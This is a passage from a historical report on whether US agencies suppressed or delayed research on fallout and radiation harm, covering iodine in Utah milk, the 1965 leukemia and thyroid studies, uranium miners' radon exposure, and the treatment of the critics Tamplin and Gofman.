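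Dunning was the person best qualified to review Knapp's estimate, but he also had the most to lose if it was right. He had written the criteria for protecting people around the site, including the rule about food, and Knapp's results implied that those criteria had missed the largest dose. His role as a reviewer was an example of the Commission's structural conflict of interest.

Dunning would also have found it hard to dismiss Knapp's milk ratios as too high, because his own were similar. In 1959 he had told Congress how much iodine to expect in milk after a nuclear war. Notes filed with the Utah health department's letter convert his figures into the ratio Knapp used. The result is about 87,000 picocuries per litre for each mR per hour at 24 hours, near the top of Knapp's range, and up to 600,000 after a correction for rough ground.

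Dunning had also estimated that an infant who kept drinking the milk would receive at least 22 rads for each microcurie of iodine-131 on a square metre of pasture, as Blumenthal and colleagues quote him. For St. George after Harry, that gives a dose of more than 500 rads. Dunning may not have believed that children in Utah had actually received so much, since a planner for nuclear war has reason to err on the high side. But he had the numbers to make the calculation four years before Knapp did.

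Wright Langham, a radiation specialist at Los Alamos, chaired a special committee to review the paper. Its other members were Cyril Comar, John Gofman, Julian Nielson and Oliver Placak. Gofman worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory. Placak ran the Public Health Service's monitoring around the site, which Knapp had criticized for sampling milk too late and in too few places. The members had the right expertise, though several worked for organisations with a stake in the outcome.

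On 27 June Knapp (1963) sent Dunham a reply to Dunning and Woodruff. He wrote from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that worked for the Pentagon, and described the study as one he had prepared for the Commission. He sent copies to Dunning, Woodruff and every member of the committee, so the reviewers had his answers as well as the objections.

The Commission issued the paper as a technical report, *Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids*. The record of the Joint Committee's hearings that August includes more than 160 pages of Knapp's material. Another scientist soon extended his method in the *Nature* article *Iodine-131 Fallout in Milk*.

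### How far "suppression" fits

The word does not fit the paper itself very well. Less than three months passed between the June version and the August hearings, which is not long to answer 18 pages of criticism of a disputed paper. The estimate for St. George also stayed in the paper, and rose from 76–380 rads in the March draft to 120–440 rads. Knapp's final report made the kind of improvement a review ought to produce by comparing his calculated thyroid levels with measurements in people on Utah dairy farms, a test the March draft lacked.

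Woodruff's two covering notes suggest that the safety office had more than scientific objections to the paper. If he and Dunning were trying to stop it for those other reasons, that was attempted suppression, and it failed.

The case that the Commission held back data is stronger. On 10 August 1963 Mays wrote that he could estimate the old doses more reliably "when (if?)" someone released the gamma readings from 1962. Knapp had used those readings in his March draft. Without them, Mays had to use air measurements, which he considered less reliable, while a better calculation was circulating inside the Commission. He accepted that there might be legitimate security reasons for not disclosing the size of the 1962 bombs. It is less clear what secret information a gamma reading from a Utah pasture would have revealed a year later.

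The more serious failure came earlier, when the Commission did not measure iodine in local milk during the tests of the early 1950s. It therefore had no finding to suppress. Blumenthal and colleagues argued that scientists could have worked out the danger from gamma readings by 1954, and the Commission's own estimates for the sheep support this. By 1959, the Windscale data and Dunning's testimony left little excuse for overlooking the danger. Yet the public had heard that "the hazard has been successfully confined to the controlled areas".

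Families warned about iodine in milk would have needed only to use powdered milk, or milk from elsewhere, for the few weeks the iodine took to decay. Blumenthal and colleagues knew of no such warning before the summer of 1962. In 1953, the Commission had told people in St. George to stay indoors for three hours, but this did not protect them from iodine in milk.

### What Knapp wanted the monitors to do

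In the March draft, Knapp asked for survey flights to find unexpected hot spots and for portable instruments that could test milk on the spot. He wanted a list of every family cow and dairy herd within 150 miles of the site, and a way to quickly find others within 500 miles.

Knapp also proposed that if the gamma reading 24 hours after a test exceeded 0.2 mR per hour where dairy cows were grazing, monitors should warn the owners that their milk might reach 5,000 to 20,000 picocuries per litre, and sample it at least every other day. A reading of 0.2 mR per hour implies an open-field total of 24 mR, about one four-hundredth of the 10 R at which Dunning's 1955 rule called for food sampling. The level at St. George had been 135 times Knapp's trigger.

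Even so, Knapp did not tell anyone to avoid drinking the milk. Pendleton's team, by contrast, wanted dairies to divert any milk above 1,000 picocuries per litre to cheese and other products that keep until the iodine decays, and recommended powdered or canned milk for infants and pregnant women.

That August, the St. Louis committee still called the monitoring inadequate in *Local fallout*, the published account of its testimony. Earlier that month, the United States had signed the treaty that moved its tests underground. This removed the largest source of new iodine before anyone could try Knapp's proposals on it. After an underground test called Pike vented in 1964, the Public Health Service's laboratory in Las Vegas studied radioiodine on dairy farms, the kind of follow-up Knapp had asked for. Later analysts also used his milk ratios to estimate thyroid doses from fallout.

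## What happened to the 1965 studies of leukemia and thyroid disease in Utah?

In the autumn of 1965 the Public Health Service had results showing that more people in southern Utah, near the Nevada Test Site, had died of leukemia than national rates predicted, and that schoolchildren there had more lumps in their thyroid glands than children in Arizona. Commission officials disputed the leukemia study and considered trying to stop the survey of schoolchildren. The Service carried out the survey anyway and soon released its early results. It never published the leukemia study, which became public in January 1979 after the *Washington Post* obtained a copy.

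Congress had asked for this research. The Public Health Service's *Utah-Nevada Population Study*, a status report sent to the Surgeon General in October 1965, traces the research to the August 1963 hearings on fallout. Representative Melvin Price, speaking for the Joint Committee, urged health officials at the hearings to find out whether exposure to fallout would cause more thyroid cancer or other diseases. The Surgeon General announced later that month that the Service was intensifying its studies.

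### Twenty-eight deaths in two counties

Edward Weiss, a public health specialist in the Service's Division of Radiological Health, studied Washington County, which includes St. George, and Iron County, which includes Cedar City. The two counties had about 20,000 residents. *Leukemia Mortality in Southwestern Utah* (Weiss, 1965) reported 28 leukemia deaths there between 1950 and 1964. There would have been 19.2 if residents had died of leukemia at the same rate as other white Americans of their age and sex.

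The Service had begun collecting death certificates from the two counties in 1958. There were six leukemia deaths in 1959, and no earlier year had more than two. Investigators went to Utah, checked hospital and doctors' records, and looked for leukemia cases misrecorded as other blood diseases. They could not confirm three of the 28 diagnoses, including that of a 66-year-old farmer whose only medical record was a certificate from a doctor who had seen him on the day he died.

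In a population this small, the number of deaths from a rare disease varies a good deal by chance. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events, gives the chance of seeing at least as many deaths as Weiss found if the counties' true risk equaled the national risk. Weiss did not compare the earlier years with the later ones, but his list of cases makes that comparison possible, assuming the expected deaths were spread evenly over the 15 years.

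| Deaths counted | Found | Expected | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1950–64 | 28 | 19.2 | 3.5% |
| All except the three doubtful diagnoses | 25 | 19.2 | 12% |
| 1950–54 | 7 | 6.4 | 46% |
| 1955–64 | 21 | 12.8 | 2% |

A 3.5 per cent chance is low enough to justify more research but not to settle the question. Leaving out the doubtful diagnoses weakens the result, but it is a little unfair to Weiss, because the national rates also come from death certificates and presumably include some doubtful diagnoses.

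The dates are more consistent with fallout than the total is. Three of the 28 people became ill before the first Nevada test, and nearly all the excess came after 1954. But the 2 per cent figure is somewhat suspect because it depends on a dividing line drawn after the deaths were known.

Weiss tested the six deaths of 1959 separately. He calculated that if the counties normally had two leukemia deaths a year, the chance of six or more in any one year was under 2 per cent. But nobody had picked out 1959 in advance. The chance that at least one of the 15 years would have six or more deaths is

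1 − (1 − 0.0166)¹⁵ = 0.22, or about 22 per cent.

Weiss, however, got his figure of two a year from the 28 deaths themselves, so his baseline already included the excess. At the national rate, the counties would have had about 1.3 deaths a year, and the chance of at least one year with six or more falls to about 3 per cent. So 1959 was a surprising year by the national rate, though not a very surprising one for a place that already had more leukemia than average.

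The six people who died had little in common. Three were Washington County children with acute leukemia, which develops quickly, and three were elderly Iron County residents with chronic forms of the disease. Weiss therefore regrouped the cases by when people became ill. Seven people, all with acute leukemia, had become ill in 1959 or 1960, and five of them were 15 or younger. He thought this cluster was the most worth investigating.

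Weiss wrote that he had nothing to link the cases to fallout, other contaminants or inherited disease, except that the patients had lived in the two counties for a long time. Two of the five young people were four when they died, in 1959 and 1962, so both were born after the Harry test contaminated the area in May 1953. Later tests could have exposed them, but southern Utah received most of its fallout in 1953.

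The size of the excess is also hard to explain by the doses officials had estimated. Gordon Dunning had put the gamma dose in the open air at 2.5 to 5 R over much of Washington County. He made no allowance for shelter, so people who spent time indoors would have received less. Even if everyone in both counties had received 5 rads, Edward Lewis's 1957 estimate of the risk gives only

20,000 people × 5 rads × 0.000002 = 0.2 extra cases a year,

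or two in ten years. The actual excess from 1955 to 1964 was about eight. Radiation from swallowed fallout would have added to the dose, and Lewis's average may understate the risk to children. Fallout could well have caused some of these deaths, but it could hardly have caused all eight unless the doses were much larger than the estimates or Lewis's figure was much too low.

### Dunning and the school survey

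In 1965 the Commission objected first to the thyroid study. On 1 June Weiss sent Dunning a proposal from scientists at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, to examine about 2,000 young people in Washington County. They wanted to look for damage to the thyroid, teeth and iris.

Examining teeth made sense because enamel forms in a known order and does not change afterwards, so a defect in a particular tooth shows roughly when the damage happened. The scientists could compare teeth that were forming in 1953 with other teeth in the same child, or with the teeth of brothers and sisters. They could also use the visit to study inherited traits that had little to do with fallout, such as the ability to taste certain chemicals.

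Dunning, then deputy director of the Division of Operational Safety, drafted a four-page reply. He never sent it but used it as the basis for a telephone call to Weiss on 14 June. He attached the draft to a later memorandum, *PHS Studies in Utah* (Dunning 1965).

Some of his advice would have improved the study. He thought it should focus on children who were the right age in 1953, because averaging over all the years from 1951 to 1962 "could conceal significant data". He also objected that the scientists had relied on readings of radioactivity in the air, which are a poor guide to how much settles on the ground. But he dismissed the available thyroid estimates. He wrote that "one individual" had produced Knapp's figures and that a committee of experts had criticized the method. He called Charles Mays's method "quite unreliable" and offered no estimate of his own.

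Dunning doubted that the thyroid examinations would give a clear answer, but he supported them "in the hope of obtaining a better response to the allegations" that fallout caused thyroid cancer. He saw no "compelling public relations need" for the dental and eye studies. He suggested that if the scientists simply wanted to use an opportunity for research, they should say so and not cite fallout to justify the studies. That was a reasonable complaint about parts of the proposal, but it is troubling that the deputy head of a safety office judged health research partly by its usefulness in public relations.

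On 27 August he wrote to Dwight Ink, the assistant general manager who dealt with the Public Health Service. By then he also had a draft of Weiss's leukemia paper, in which he found "unwarranted conclusions". He told Ink that he had discussed the school survey with Charles Dunham, the head of the Division of Biology and Medicine, and that they had decided that trying to stop the Service might do "more harm than good to the Commission".

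Dunning now expected doctors from Washington to arrive in southern Utah amid great publicity and examine schoolchildren "under the banner of fallout". He proposed that the Commission's technical staff set out the errors in the studies more formally, which might help in "averting a potential fallout scare". The memorandum contains nothing about what the Commission should do if Weiss was right.

### The meeting with the lawyers

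On 1 September an official in the office of the President's science adviser telephoned the Public Health Service to ask whether the government would be liable for any illness found by the school survey that radiation might have caused. The Service called a meeting for the next day and invited the Commission and three lawyers from its own parent department. Hardy (1965) recorded the discussion for the Service in *Meeting of PHS-AEC representatives re Utah study*.

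Ink said the commissioners wanted changes to the press release about the studies and were quite concerned about the leukemia report, which they had only just learned about. Dunning attacked the report's scientific validity. He also objected to using Safford, Arizona, for comparison in the thyroid survey and wanted to use another town in Utah instead.

The science adviser's representative asked whether the Service had kept the Commission properly informed. Donald Chadwick, the physician who headed the Division of Radiological Health, showed that he had often been in touch with Dunham. Hardy wrote that it became evident that the failure was inside the Commission, though nobody said so. Apparently the Commission's health research office had known about the work but the commissioners had not.

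The group decided that existing medical care arrangements would be adequate if the survey found only a few cases. The government would deal with more cases, or with lawsuits, one at a time. The Commission would suggest wording changes to both the press release and the leukemia paper. The Service's department could supply whatever figures it had on leukemia in other small populations.

Ink (1965) sent the commissioners a draft letter to the Surgeon General on 7 September and asked to discuss it with them the next morning. He wrote to them again about the Utah studies on 9 September, and the letter went out on 10 September.

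The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) was much more polite than Dunning had been in his memorandum. It told Surgeon General Luther Terry that it favoured health studies in southern Utah and wished to cooperate, but that its staff had "a number of problems" with Weiss's paper. It asked the Public Health Service to consult its specialists in the study of disease, and requested data on how much leukemia rates varied among groups of 20,000 "children" around the country. "Children" was presumably a slip for "people", since 20,000 was the two counties' whole population. Meanwhile, press officers from both agencies were rewriting the announcement to avoid "unwarranted concern" among the children and their parents.

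The request for data was the Commission's best scientific point. Among a hundred populations of this size, three or four would have an excess like Utah's by chance alone, and real differences in ancestry or in how well doctors diagnosed leukemia would produce more. Weiss knew this, and wrote that a suitable comparison group was hard to find. For rates of each type of leukemia, he had to use figures from Brooklyn, New York. But the Service had started watching these two counties because of fallout, before the deaths of 1959, rather than searching the country for a place with many leukemia deaths. That makes the result harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

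Commission officials also pointed out, fairly, that Weiss had few cases. He could not have found many more in a population of 20,000, although studying a larger area would have helped. Dunning's complaint about "unwarranted conclusions" is harder to accept, at least for the version dated 14 September, in which Weiss was very cautious. He may have revised the paper after the meeting.

### What the doctors found in the schools

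The Service and Utah's health department announced the school survey on 16 September, and the examinations began the next day. By the end of the month, teams of three doctors had examined about 2,200 children in Washington County and about 1,400 in Graham County, Arizona, which includes Safford.

Under the original proposal's method, each doctor watched the child's neck during three swallows of water and then felt it from behind. A thyroid counted as enlarged if the doctor could both see and feel it. The doctors also recorded any nodules, separate lumps that are usually harmless but occasionally cancerous. They worked independently because one doctor may feel a lump that another misses.

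The number of cases depended heavily on how many doctors had to agree.

| Standard | Washington County, Utah | Graham County, Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected nodules | about 70 | about 25 |
| At least two of the three doctors found a visible, nodular gland | 40 | 8 |
| All six doctors agreed after a second examination | 17 | 0 |

The middle row comes from the Public Health Service's *Thyroid abnormalities revealed by field study of Utah and Arizona students*, which Chadwick drafted on 4 October. The other counts come from Glenn Seaborg's report to President Lyndon Johnson (1965). Seaborg, a chemist, then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Chadwick reported 18 agreed cases in Utah, but one was a 30-year-old student who had recently moved there. Sixteen of the other 17 had lived in Utah all their lives.

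The rate of suspected nodules among those examined was about twice as high in Utah. When two doctors had to agree, the rate was about three times as high, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. But the doctors presumably knew which county they were in, which could have influenced their judgement as they felt for nodules.

Utah also had a long history of goitre, or enlargement of the thyroid, going back at least to the medical examinations of First World War recruits. Dunning therefore had a good scientific reason to want a comparison with another Utah town. But fallout had reached much of Utah, so a second town there might also have been exposed.

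The Commission had recent evidence that fallout could cause thyroid nodules. In the same report, Seaborg told Johnson about people in the Marshall Islands who were exposed to fallout from a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. Doctors had found definite thyroid abnormalities, including one cancer, in 11 of 82 exposed people, and no nodular disease in an unexposed group. The exposed people's thyroid doses were much higher than most estimates for Utah. The children had received about 1,000 rads from radioactive iodine, plus a large external dose. The Marshall Islands cases made the Utah findings worth pursuing, but could not show what had caused them.

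Early in 1966 the new Surgeon General, William Stewart, announced that doctors had found no cancers among the Utah children. Time reported that 13 of those with the most prominent nodules had gone into a Salt Lake City hospital without publicity, to avoid a panic. Eight were free of cancer, and tests on the other five were continuing. Doctors found several inflamed thyroids, proportionately more in St. George than in Safford. Stewart said this condition seemed to be increasing in many parts of the country and that there was no proof that radiation was responsible. Robert Pendleton, who had measured iodine in Utah's milk in 1962, called the announcement "the same old bunkum".

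The absence of cancer was weak evidence that the doses had been safe. Even Knapp's estimates implied fewer than ten lifetime cancers among the county's infants, and the survey took place just twelve years after the Harry test. Researchers continued to follow the group, and Stone, Stanford and colleagues were still using its records in *Childhood Thyroid Radioiodine Exposure and Subsequent Infertility in the Intermountain Fallout Cohort* (2012).

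### What to tell the parents, the press and the President

Chadwick's memorandum of 4 October was mainly about what to do with the early results. The examining doctors wanted prompt tests, including biopsies, in which a doctor removes a little tissue to check for cancer. So far, officials had told the parents only that their children needed further tests. The parents knew roughly what the survey was for, but nobody had explained the possible diagnosis or what the tests might involve.

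Chadwick warned that exaggerated press reports could hamper weapons testing and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and that any real or apparent attempt to "cover up" the results would badly damage the government's reputation. If the studies found harm that radiation from the tests might have caused, he wanted officials to inform the President, who could decide how to release the information with regard to defence, foreign relations and nuclear energy.

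In the meantime, Chadwick saw three ways to handle questions about the children. The Service could decline to answer because the study was unfinished, give a prepared statement to reporters who asked, or publish the statement without waiting for questions. He recommended publishing it, after the "customary clearance" with the Commission and the White House.

He explained that clearance a week later. Since the middle of 1962, at the White House's instruction, his division had sent it every proposed press release about test fallout, with copies to the Commission for comment. The Service was a separate agency and did not test weapons, but it could not speak freely about fallout. Part of the pressure to reassure the public therefore came from the White House, not just the Commission.

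By then the Service had put off the biopsies, citing the seriousness of the "individual health and national policy issues" in performing the procedure on so many children. It arranged for a panel of nationally known thyroid specialists to examine the children first. A second opinion before surgery on a child's neck was sensible, and Chadwick said the possible diseases allowed time for it. But he also cited national policy, which was not a medical reason to delay a test.

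Seaborg told the President on 26 October that the Service and Utah's health department planned to announce the initial results the next day. The counts of 70 and 25 became public. They came from the broadest of the three comparisons, which made the gap between the counties look smallest but the number of affected children look largest. Officials took about four weeks to prepare the announcement, which is not long for unfinished research, and the survey does not look like a case of suppression.

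### How the leukemia study became public

Chadwick gave the Surgeon General the leukemia paper's main result in October 1965, adding that nobody could yet judge its significance. A *Washington Post* reporter later obtained the paper under the Freedom of Information Act, and the newspaper published the story on 8 January 1979. Eight days later, a law firm asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a copy of the paper in a letter, *Freedom of Information Request* (1979), and enclosed the article.

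The newspaper's headline accused the government of ignoring an "Atomic Test Leukemia Link", which was more than Weiss had claimed. Weiss, who had retired by then, told the newspaper that his study was inconclusive but that officials should have pursued the possible connection. The newspaper found no later leukemia studies in the area except those covering two small towns in Iron County. At a hearing in Salt Lake City that April, Senator Edward Kennedy released newly declassified documents on fallout. He called them "the tip of the iceberg" in *Documents to Be Released at Senate Health Subcommittee Hearing* (Kennedy, 1979).

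Weak evidence does not fully explain why the Service left the paper unpublished, because in 1967 it published another inconclusive study by Weiss. In *Surgically Treated Thyroid Disease Among Young People in Utah, 1948-1962*, Weiss, Olsen and colleagues found 39 thyroid cancers among Utah residents under 30 between 1958 and 1962, compared with 17 expected from New York State rates. They warned that pathologists had begun to classify as cancer some growths they would earlier have called benign, and that doctors in a region with much goitre might look harder for thyroid disease. Most of the patients were in their twenties, so they had not been infants in 1953.

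The 1967 paper is also evidence that the government did not block every unwelcome finding about Utah. It was at least as alarming as the leukemia study, and it mentioned iodine from the Nevada tests. Yet a leading public health journal published it, and the director of Utah's health department was a coauthor.

The Commission's role in the leukemia paper's disappearance is uncertain. Its officials disliked the paper, partly out of concern about publicity, and pressed for changes. But neither the letter to Terry nor Hardy's record of the meeting contains a request to withhold it, and the decision to publish was the Service's. The Service can plausibly be accused of suppression, because it withheld a result it considered important enough to report to the Surgeon General and gave the public no scientific reason. It could have published the 28 deaths with Weiss's own warnings and the Commission's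 criticisms, which would have let other researchers check whether the excess continued.

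## How were researchers treated who found harm among miners, workers and the public?

Edward Weiss's leukemia paper went unpublished, but he continued to study fallout for the Public Health Service. Duncan Holaday found dangerous levels of radioactive gas in uranium mines and kept his study going by agreeing not to warn the miners. Arthur Tamplin criticised the limits on public exposure to radiation and lost eleven of his twelve staff. Thomas Mancuso lost the contract for his study of workers at the Hanford plutonium plant after the Commission had closed. The evidence of retaliation is good in Tamplin's case and much weaker in Mancuso's.

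### Radon in the uranium mines

In 1948 the Commission promised to buy American uranium ore at a guaranteed price. Prospectors and companies opened hundreds of mines on the Colorado Plateau, which covers parts of Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work in the mines.

Uranium decays in several steps to radium, which gives off a gas called radon. Radon decays into radioactive forms of polonium, lead and bismuth, known as radon daughters, which cling to dust. A miner breathes out most of the gas, but the daughters lodge in his lungs. There the polonium emits alpha particles, which travel less than a tenth of a millimetre in tissue and so deposit all their energy in nearby cells.

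Doctors had known since 1879 that miners on what is now the German-Czech border were dying of lung cancer. In 1942 Wilhelm Hueper, of the National Cancer Institute, published a review that pointed to radon as the cause, but the dose from the gas seemed too small. According to *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter in the report of a presidential committee on radiation experiments (ACHRE), William Bale and John Harley showed in 1951 that most of the dose came from radon's radioactive decay products, known as its daughters. Counting them made the calculated dose to the lung 76 times larger, enough to explain the cancers.

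By then Holaday, a sanitary engineer at the Public Health Service, was measuring radon in American mines. In February 1950 he reported that levels in four mines on the Navajo reservation were "beyond all expectations" and called for controls as soon as possible. In January 1951, Service staff told Commission officials that the radon would probably injure miners and that ordinary ventilation could reduce it.

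The Service had no right to enter private mines, so its researchers promised the owners not to alarm the men. Holaday later testified that this was routine in industrial surveys. He also said, "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing". In 1952 the Service announced its early results and said it had found no evidence of damage to health. This was accurate but misleading, because lung cancer takes ten years or more to appear and few of the men had worked underground for even five. The first federal warning to miners that ACHRE could find was a 1959 pamphlet, which mentioned lung cancer but not how great the risk was.

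The researchers withheld their findings from the miners to keep access to the mines, which is suppression as this report defines it. The Public Health Service made this bargain with the mine owners. The Commission contributed by leaving the mines as they were.

### The only buyer

Merril Eisenbud, a health specialist in the Commission's New York office, proposed in 1948 that the Commission write health protection into its contracts with uranium mine operators. His office, which then bought the Commission's raw materials, was already doing this with beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs. The Division of Biology and Medicine and the Raw Materials Division rejected the idea, saying the law gave the Commission no authority over health in the mines. The Commission then moved uranium buying to Washington. Eisenbud recalled that the head of the New York office and many of its staff resigned over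 the move.

The legal argument had some force, because Congress had given the Commission control of ore only after its removal "from its place of deposit in nature". But the Commission was the only buyer, so it could have set conditions without being a regulator. It could also have asked Congress for clearer powers. It had the same doubts about its authority over private beryllium plants, yet its New York office enforced limits there. ACHRE suggests that publicity made the difference, because beryllium made people ill quickly and newspapers reported the deaths.

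At a closed meeting in January 1956, Roy Albert of the Division of Biology and Medicine told the Commission's medical advisers that the tentative decision was to "sit tight" and let the states act. Eisenbud replied that the mines existed only because the government needed uranium. If the price of ore did not cover ventilation, he said, "we will have to change the price".

The Commission did act where its authority was undisputed. In 1959 it arranged inspections of the mines it leased to private operators and temporarily closed sections that failed. Radon levels in those mines fell sharply within ten months. The Commission also helped pay for the Service's research.

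There is no sign that the Commission punished Holaday, but Hueper alleged retaliation. In a 1952 memorandum, he wrote that the director of his institute had ordered him to remove the European cancer figures from a talk to Colorado doctors. He said the director did so at the request of Shields Warren, who then headed the Commission's Division of Biology and Medicine. Hueper refused to give the talk. According to Hueper, Warren also asked the institute to dismiss him for "bad judgment". He kept his job, but a colleague recalled that he could no longer travel west of the Mississippi for research. Hueper's memorandum is good evidence because he wrote it at the time, but the claim that Warren sought his dismissal depends on his word.

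### How many miners died

By 1960 the Service had recorded enough deaths to compare the death rate with ordinary rates. The first two rows below come from Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), and the last from ACHRE.

| Results up to | Miners studied | Lung cancer deaths | Deaths expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 907, underground for more than three years | 5 | about 1 |
| 1962 | 768, underground for at least five years | 11 | about 1 |
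| 1990 | about 4,100 | 410 | about 75 |

By 1990 there had been about 335 excess deaths among the miners. Radon may not have caused all of them, since many of the miners smoked and smokers' lungs seem especially vulnerable to it. A 1994 analysis of eleven groups of miners attributed more than half of the lung cancers among the white miners in this study to radon. Even that share would be a far clearer effect than any that researchers had found in the towns near the Nevada site.

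### The fight over a limit in 1967

In 1955 state, federal and industry representatives agreed on a target, called the working level, of 100 picocuries of radon per litre of air, with 300 picocuries of its decay products. One survey of 48 mines found a median of 3,100 picocuries of radon per litre, 31 times the target. A miner who works at the working level for a month receives one "working-level month", or 12 in a year.

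For years, nobody in the federal government enforced this target in private mines. In the spring of 1967 the *Washington Post* published a series on dying miners, which included an official estimate that 1,150 would die of lung cancer by 1985. Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz learned from the coverage that a 1936 law on government contracts might let him act. On 4 May the Federal Radiation Council split evenly. The Commission and the Departments of Defense and Agriculture voted for a limit of one working level, while Labor, Interior, and Health, Education, and Welfare voted for 0.3. The next day Wirtz announced the lower limit, which allowed a miner 3.6 working-level months of exposure a year.

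The Commission told the Joint Committee that instruments could not reliably measure such low levels and that ventilation might not achieve them. It was also concerned about uranium supplies and the growth of nuclear power. Wirtz answered that he would not weigh profit against miners' lives, but his scientific case soon weakened when the Public Health Service withdrew the calculation behind the 0.3 limit, admitting that its mathematical model could not predict deaths reliably. In July Wirtz accepted 12 working-level months a year for the time being.

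Walker calls the stricter limit arbitrary, and he is right that the data available in 1967 could not distinguish between the two proposals. But over 30 years a miner could accumulate 360 working-level months under the Commission's limit and 108 under Wirtz's. The 1994 analysis found that risk rises roughly in proportion to exposure, in which case the Commission's limit allowed more than three times as much extra risk as Wirtz's.

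The warnings that mines would close also deserve some scepticism. In 1960 Colorado's deputy commissioner of mines said that up to 98 per cent of the state's uranium mines would have to stop work if they had to meet the working level. By May 1968, 85 to 90 per cent of the mines in a survey of 120 met it. The same official predicted in 1967 that Wirtz's limit would close 95 per cent of Colorado's underground mines. A later consultants' study for the Council concluded that, given about two years, operators could reduce exposure to 4 working-level months a year with little economic harm. The new Environmental Protection Agency adopted that limit in 1971, over the Commission's objections.

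ACHRE found "no credible barriers to federal action" in the earlier years. The judge who rejected the miners' lawsuit in 1984 had been more sympathetic to the officials, citing the urgent need for uranium. But ACHRE found no record of officials giving national security as their reason for leaving the mines unventilated, and Holaday testified that nobody had told him to hold back for that reason.

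### Sternglass and the missing infants

The dispute over public exposure began in the late 1960s, when Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, claimed that fallout had killed 375,000 American infants between 1951 and 1966. Infant mortality had fallen quickly from 1935 to 1950 and more slowly afterwards. Sternglass assumed without good reason that the fast decline should have continued, and attributed every death above that projection to fallout.

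Much of the early decline came from antibiotics and other medical advances, which could not keep cutting deaths at the same rate forever. Patricia Lindop and Joseph Rotblat, British scientists who often disagreed with the Commission, showed that extending the same trend backwards implied that every American infant had died less than a century earlier. Alice Stewart of Oxford, whose research linking X-rays in pregnancy to childhood cancer had influenced Sternglass, also rejected his conclusion. The Commission's criticism in this case was an ordinary scientific one and was correct.

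Tamplin, a biophysicist at the Commission's Livermore laboratory in California, wrote one of the best rebuttals. He argued that Sternglass had exaggerated the effect of fallout at least a hundredfold. But by his calculation, fallout might have caused as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths.

John Totter, who headed the Division of Biology and Medicine, liked the rebuttal but not the new estimate. In August 1969 he telephoned Tamplin and Tamplin's superior, John Gofman. He suggested that Tamplin publish the criticism of Sternglass in *Environment*, a magazine for general readers, and send his own estimate to a peer-reviewed technical journal. Totter thought the estimate was wrong, and cited animal experiments that contradicted it. Asking for peer review was reasonable, but his plan would have given the public only the reassuring part of the paper and left the estimate to specialists.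 Tamplin refused. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published both parts that December, and the Commission did not try to stop it.

Gofman, a physician and chemist who had founded Livermore's biomedical programme in 1963, reacted more angrily than Tamplin. He had not always opposed the Commission. In 1957 he had told a public relations society that nobody had proved any harm from bomb tests, a position he later called senseless. He had also sat on the committee that reviewed Harold Knapp's iodine paper. In an interview published in the Department of Energy's *Oral Histories*, he said Charles Dunham had asked the reviewers to talk Knapp out of publishing because publication would make the Commission look like liars. This is the most direct evidence that a senior official tried to suppress Knapp's paper, but Gofman was recalling the conversation three decades later, after a long and bitter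 quarrel with the agency.

### Seventeen thousand cancers

In the autumn of 1969 Gofman and Tamplin turned from fallout to nuclear power. Federal guidelines allowed the public an average of 0.17 rad a year from nuclear activities. The two men estimated that if every American received this dose every year of their lives, 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth of that level.

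The size of the risk they were assuming is easy to work out. The United States had about 200 million people, so the total dose would be

200,000,000 people × 0.17 rad = 34 million person-rads a year.

Gofman and Tamplin estimated that if 200 million people were exposed to radiation at the limit, about 0.17 rads a year, it would cause 17,000 cancers a year, or one for every 2,000 person-rads. They later raised their total to 32,000. Edward Lewis's 1957 estimate covered only leukemia, at 0.000002 cases a year per person for each rad received. Thirty years at the limit adds up to about 5 rads, which at Lewis's rate would cause 2,000 cases a year in the same population. Most of the difference came from Gofman and Tamplin's view that radiation causes all the major forms of cancer.

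The Commission's staff made two objections. Like Lewis's critics, they doubted that risks measured after large, quick doses applied to small doses spread over years. Nobody could yet settle that dispute. The staff also said that the whole country could never receive the limit, because it applied at the boundary of a nuclear plant. Theos Thompson, a commissioner, estimated that all the plants then operating, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year.

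Gofman and Tamplin had admitted in their first paper that exposures were nowhere near the limit, but they argued that a limit should be safe if people reached it. This was a good argument about the limit, but it was little help in estimating how many people nuclear power was harming. Many newspaper readers could easily have mistaken it for a claim about actual harm.

### What happened to Gofman and Tamplin

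The commissioners discussed requiring scientists at their laboratories to get approval before making public statements. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman and Gofman's former teacher, argued strongly against this, and the commissioners decided to let other scientists criticize Gofman and Tamplin instead. At Livermore, however, Roger Batzel, an associate director, pressed Tamplin late in 1969 to change a paper for a scientific meeting, particularly a passage calling for a halt to new reactors. Batzel worried that people would take it for the laboratory's official position.

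Walker treats this as censorship. The editing is well documented, but its severity is disputed. Gofman said Batzel left little but "the prepositions and conjunctions", and that Tamplin could give the original version only as a private citizen, at his own expense. At the time, Tamplin told a trade newsletter that his superiors merely wanted him to "cool it" or change his wording, and the paper he delivered was still a forceful attack.

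The quarrel became uglier in 1970, when Gofman said publicly that there was "not a shred of honesty" in any Commission official. He accused an industry group of lying, and Livermore's director told him to stop sending libellous letters or leave. Around the same time, Commission staff wrote a paper weighing the benefits and drawbacks of "definitive action with respect to Gofman and Tamplin". Seaborg again advised against firing them.

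In July the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff. Gofman had lost two of twelve, but he did not see this as punishment, since other parts of the laboratory had suffered similar cuts. Batzel said that the whole laboratory's budget had shrunk, that seven of Tamplin's people had moved by mutual agreement, and that the work of three others no longer justified support. The Commission added that the cuts hardly affected the two men's work on radiation limits, because that work relied on published studies.

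Walker was not convinced by these explanations. He could not establish whether the Commission voted on the cut or officials made it informally, but he concluded that it was "retaliatory in intent and effect". His judgement is more credible because he was the official historian of the Commission's successor and considered Gofman and Tamplin self-righteous and often inaccurate. The evidence for a motive is circumstantial. Tamplin's work became a low priority only after he criticised nuclear power, his group suffered far more than others, and officials had been discussing what to do about him. The cuts did not silence either man, and the publicity probably helped them.

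### The Academy's answer

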